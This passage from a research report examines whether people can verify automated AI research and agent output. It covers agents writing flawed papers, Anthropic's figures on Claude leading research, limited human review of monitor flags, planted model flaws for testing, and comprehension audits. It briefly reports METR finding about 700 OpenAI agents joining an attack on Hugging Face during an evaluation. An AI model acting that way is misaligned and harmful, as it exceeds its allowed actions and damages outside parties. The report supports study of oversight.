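AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experiment cannot show how good this reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

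Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, although that agent did find some realistic data. Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, though they disclose this and have published the reviews. Companies have since released stronger models.

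Neither question was mainly about making AI more capable, so the study does not show that agents are better at capability research than at safety research. But across this study and the experiment on ten faults, the same model did well when it had a score showing which ideas worked, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as good evidence. The tasks and software also differed, so the score may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the difference suggests that agents will struggle with the parts of both fields that are harder to measure. That would hurt safety research more if, as Griffin and Carlsmith suspect, it depends more on those parts.

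Experts who had spent months on each question could tell that the papers were poor, and the log analysis found no significant attempt to deceive them. A polished paper with a subtle error would be a harder test of whether people can check automated safety research.

### How much research Claude leads

AI companies are already using AI in their research, before these questions are settled. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude has not reached full autonomy in any part of the work it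 measured.

Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, such as messages between employees, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Those models might overstate or understate Claude's role, and outside readers cannot easily tell which. The estimate also covers only who did the work, not whether it was correct. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could make such figures easier to check.

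The company also reported that in one week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for work done by AI itself. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. On these figures, automated capability work received about seven times as much computing power as automated safety work. This gives no reason to assume that the two are advancing together, though it does not prove that safety research is falling behind, since safety experiments often need less computing power.

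People can review far less AI activity than automated systems can. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Because this system screens for dangerous behaviour, Anthropic can learn little from even those 50 cases about whether the agents' research is sound.

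### Evidence that safety research is keeping pace

The most serious failures of a new model may be ones that nobody has measured, so higher scores on existing benchmarks would not be enough to show that safety research is keeping up. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to forecast the failures of each new generation of models from what researchers know about earlier ones. Developers could publish these forecasts before testing a new model, and outside testers who had not seen them could then look for failures. If the forecasts predicted most of the serious failures over several generations, and researchers had fixes ready before each release, that would be good evidence that safety research was keeping up. If the forecasts missed a growing share of failures, that would be evidence that it was falling behind.

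This method counts only the failures that testers find. To estimate how many they miss, experimenters could give some models hidden flaws and ask automated safety researchers to assess them alongside normal models. Showing with 95% confidence that the automated researchers miss fewer than 1% of such flaws would take about 300 flawed models, and the researchers would have to catch every one without raising too many false alarms. Even then, flaws that arise naturally might be harder to find than planted ones.

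Kirgis and colleagues' method could test Griffin's comparison more directly. Researchers could give the same agents many unpublished questions, half from capability research and half from safety research, matched for difficulty. Reviewers would judge all the papers without knowing which ones came from agents. Later experiments would show how often the reviewers had accepted a wrong result in each field. If the error rates were similar and stayed similar as the agents improved, Griffin's argument would be much weaker.

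The comparison would still leave out questions that no later experiment can safely settle, such as what an AI system would do once it could overpower its developers. People would have to answer those questions using indirect evidence, such as the system's internal computations, and arguments about what that evidence implies.

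## Do people act on AI output that nobody has checked?

Both sides of the dispute depend on whether people who cannot check an AI system's work usually hold back or use it anyway. The argument that hard-to-verify output limits misuse relies partly on attackers hesitating to risk their time, money or safety on advice they cannot judge. If they act on the advice anyway, they may still fail when it is wrong, but correct advice will work as well as if they had checked it. Similarly, if overseers approve work without checking it, their approval does not protect anyone from its errors.

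### Why checking becomes the expensive part

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use an economic model to explain why people might stop checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work.) The model has four main quantities:

- The *cost to automate*, *c*ₐ, is what it costs to get an AI agent to do a task.
- The *cost to verify*, *c*ₕ, is what it costs for a person to check the result.
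- The *measurability gap*, Δ*m* = *m*ₐ − *m*ₕ, is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.
- The *verifiable share*, *s*ᵥ, is the share of agents' work that people can afford to check.

Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by the two costs. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
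|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone", such as a short piece of code | "Runaway risk zone", such as a year of decisions by an AI agent |
| Hard to automate | "Human artisan zone", such as repairing an old roof | "Pure tacit zone", such as guiding a team through a crisis |

They expect the cost to automate to fall much faster than the cost to verify. More computing power and accumulated knowledge make AI work cheaper, while checking takes human hours and experience, and sometimes a long wait to see the outcome. Suppose a report costs $100 to produce with AI and $100 to check. If the production cost halves every year and the checking cost falls by 5% a year, after five years the report costs about $3 to produce and $77 to check. Skipping the check would save half the total cost at first and 96% five years later.

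The model's most doubtful assumption is that checking will stay difficult. Formal proof checkers and other technical aids already make some kinds of checking much easier, and Catalini and colleagues themselves think better tools for observing agents could narrow the gap. Their prediction is most plausible for tasks where checking requires human judgement or a long wait for results.

### Who pays for an unchecked error

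Whether a company checks AI output also depends on who bears the loss from errors. For example, suppose a task costs $100 by hand and $1 with AI, and having a person check the AI's output costs $60. Without a check, 2% of outputs contain an error that does $5,000 of damage, an average of $100 per output. For simplicity, assume that work done or checked by a person contains no errors.

| | Cost to the company if it pays for all damage | Cost to the company if it pays for a fifth | Total cost to everyone |
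|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| AI with a human check | $61 | $61 | $61 |
| AI without a check | $101 | $21 | $101 |

A company will check if it pays for all the damage but skip the check if it pays for only a fifth, even though skipping is the most expensive option overall. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks good by the available measures while its faults build up unseen. In the worst case, they expect a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars while real usefulness declines.

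Some organisations are slow to adopt AI where errors can do serious harm, partly because they may be held responsible. A hospital, for example, may have to answer for a patient's injury. A company whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers has less reason to wait, which helps explain why others hurry. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray reports that Catalini compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

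Companies can also use one AI system to check another. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose 10 out of 100 outputs are wrong and the company believes its AI checker catches nine of them. It will expect one error among the 91 outputs that pass. If the checker catches only five because of shared blind spots, there will be five errors among the 95 that pass. The company cannot detect the difference without an independent check. The problem depends on how similar the systems are, and a checker from another developer may share fewer blind spots.

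### What people say they do

Most people who use AI say they check its output at least sometimes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

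People gave sensible reasons for checking, such as sending the work to a client or having seen the AI invent references. Those who didn't check often said the task was unimportant or that they trusted the AI. One person said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew.

These answers are weak evidence about how well people check. People may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible, and checking might mean anything from a glance to an hour with the original sources. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. The survey also dates from May 2025, and people's habits may have changed as AI systems improved. People who try to check can also fail, as Zhang and colleagues found with biology novices.

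About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked a result when it looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that this approach fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to notice. It also works worst for users who know little about the subject, who most need to check the output.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Records of what people did are better evidence than surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI.

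In early 2025, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI explains only part of this increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it, and output was also rising across the company. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

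| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The number of pull requests with a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, but the amount of code grew far more.

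The code showed no obvious decline in quality. Developers merged (accepted) most pull requests throughout, though the rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

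This evidence does not rule out a slower or less visible decline in quality. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts capture only the faults that somebody noticed, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. Neither measure covers security holes, failures that customers experience, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also chose which pull requests to label as AI-written, so it may have labelled safer changes more often. A fair test would have experts closely inspect a random sample of code from before and after the change, without knowing which was which.

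Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI coding agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. It reports that people kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that the rate for those that did was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

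Bodkin and colleagues found a clearer change in how closely people reviewed the code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with AI and by 54% for those without it. If pull requests get longer, reviewers can write more comments on each one and still examine each line less closely. Fewer comments per line could also mean the code had fewer faults.

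### Fewer errors and more harm

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, imagines an agency that reviews applications. AI helps people submit three times as many, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The number of harmful approvals changes by a factor of

3 × 1/2 = 1.5

so it rises by half. If the agency used to receive 1,000 applications and wrongly approve 2% of them, it made 20 harmful approvals. With 3,000 applications and a 1% error rate, it makes 30.

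The software company that He and colleagues studied shows a mild version of this pattern. They estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so there were more reverts even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests.

Whether this is worse overall depends on what the agency reviews. If it reviews medicines, it will also approve many more useful ones, and a patient who takes any one medicine will be safer than before. The total number of mistakes matters most when each one harms many people or when a single one could be catastrophic.

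Naito also argues that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred documents tends to read the next one less carefully. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 documents, 10% contain errors, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. A better AI system then reduces the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers become less attentive and catch only 40%.

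| | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents, 10% with errors | 800 | 200 |
| 10,000 documents, 1% with errors | 40 | 60 |
| 50,000 documents, 1% with errors | 200 | 300 |

In this invented example, errors become ten times rarer, but the number that reviewers miss falls only to about a third of what it was. If the better system also leads people to submit five times as many documents, reviewers miss more errors than they did at the start. They also catch far fewer, so a manager who looks only at the errors they report would think things had improved.

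Reviewers become more lenient when errors are rare, and also when they are short of time. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if submissions keep growing. Naito calculates that if an agency's workload grows by 30% a year, doubling its capacity offsets about 2.6 years of growth.

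Naito's model is theoretical, and it excludes work that a computer can check. It also assumes that anyone may submit, so an agency that controls its own caseload could avoid the problem.

### When an AI agent acts directly

A reviewer at an agency or software company has a chance to stop bad work before anyone uses it, but an AI agent that can run programs, send messages or spend money may act on its own output before anyone can check it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours to approve them all, so people tend to approve a whole task in advance and look only at what an automated monitor flags.

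AI companies are moving towards less human checking of AI output. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding system Claude Code, who describes a future stage at which most agents are started by other agents and people look mainly at exceptions. He says Anthropic is pushing towards it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. These are individual accounts, but both men work with some of the most capable systems. The company studied by He and colleagues also began to approve some code automatically near the end of the study.

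METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before.

Checking an AI's action afterwards is enough when people can undo it, as with a change to a file that has a backup. Checking afterwards is too late for a leaked password or a payment to a criminal. Requiring approval for irreversible actions would keep a person involved where it matters most, but someone still has to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible, and the person approving them has to understand what they are approving.

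### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this understanding directly at leading AI companies. Their "comprehension audits" would work roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because there are signs that people have not reviewed the work.
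2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they tell the team.
3. At short notice, they question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer.
4. The auditors decide whether someone on the team understands each important part.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands what it has done. Repeated failures have more serious consequences.

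The team has to explain what it built, why it made its main decisions and how it reached its results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can.

A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits give about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at showing that a company has generally lost track of its research, but they could easily miss a single badly understood project.

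Seventeen 90-minute meetings with five people each would take about 130 hours of staff time, which a large company could easily afford. Preparation would cost more, because auditors need to know as much as the company's own experts, and few such people are independent of the industry. The largest cost would come from paused releases. Companies racing each other would have a strong incentive to weaken the rules, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest government mandates and an outside board to protect against these pressures.

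They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried such audits. Even a perfect audit would show only that people understand their work, and people can fully understand an experiment while sharing a false assumption about what it proves. But a team that cannot explain an experiment is unlikely to find that assumption. The prospect of an audit may also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them.

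### Refusing unchecked work and paying for mistakes

A simpler remedy is to refuse to act on AI output that nobody has checked. This prevents harm from wrong answers but also gives up the benefits of correct ones. A company that refuses alone may lose business to competitors that don't, so refusal is easier to maintain when a regulator requires it of everyone.

Refusing work that is hard to check can also lead people to make it easier to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or activity records, which a reader needs to reproduce a run. A journal that required them would at first reject work from most of the systems. But saving and publishing them usually takes little effort compared with doing the research, so many developers would probably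 start to provide them.

Naito suggests limiting how much work reaches reviewers. An agency would cap its reviewers' hours and how much each person could submit, and people with unusually long or numerous submissions would have to wait in a queue. In simulations with assumed figures, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The advantage usually disappeared if people learned to evade the rules within about six years. Queues can also delay good applications and are hardest on people with little time or money. Naito accepts that such limits would be much harder to justify in courts, where people have a right to be heard.

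Under liability, a company pays for the damage its AI systems cause. In the earlier example, where checking costs $60, the company would choose to check once it had to pay for more than 60% of the damage. Regulators would not need to know the best way to check, because the company would have its own reason to find out. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that can take responsibility for AI work, and insure it, to gain an advantage. They also recommend standard incident reports and records that auditors can inspect, so that insurers can estimate the risk.

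Strict liability works best when victims can identify the harm and the company can afford to pay. It works poorly for errors that nobody notices and for catastrophes that cost more than the company is worth. It could also discourage uses of AI that do more good than harm. Companies might respond by making an employee approve everything and take the blame, without giving that person enough time to check anything. Naito mentions this danger, as do Bodkin and colleagues. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone".

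### Losing the ability to check

All these remedies depend on people who can tell good work from bad, and relying on AI may leave fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which companies give AI the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. This is evidence that fewer young people are entering these jobs, but it doesn't show that those who enter them learn less.

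Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers used an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, and on average they did not work significantly faster. The experiments show that people can complete a task without learning much from it, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

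Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, considers the same problem in university mathematics. A student who has never worked through an integral may be unable to spot a mistake in one. Osano therefore recommends that students learn to do a kind of work before delegating it, and delegate only as much as they can verify themselves. The second rule could apply to professionals too, though it would prevent them from using AI on the problems where they need it most.

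People had similar fears about calculators. Mental arithmetic did suffer, but schools began to emphasise number sense, and the wider collapse in ability did not happen. Osano argues that the comparison is limited, because students usually learned the basics first and a calculator could do only a narrow range of tasks, so they still had to learn everything else. AI systems can attempt almost any part of mathematics, and their mistakes can look convincing. These differences weaken the comparison without proving that skills will decline, and Osano leaves open whether students must do the work themselves before they can judge it.

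AI might also help people become better at checking. Catalini and colleagues suggest using it to create practice cases, which could give beginners experience faster than ordinary work does. A trainee reviewer could examine hundreds of reports with known errors and learn immediately which ones they had missed. To find out whether such training works, employers could secretly add known errors to real work and record how many their staff catch from year to year. Naito recommends adding errors in this way to detect overloaded reviewers.
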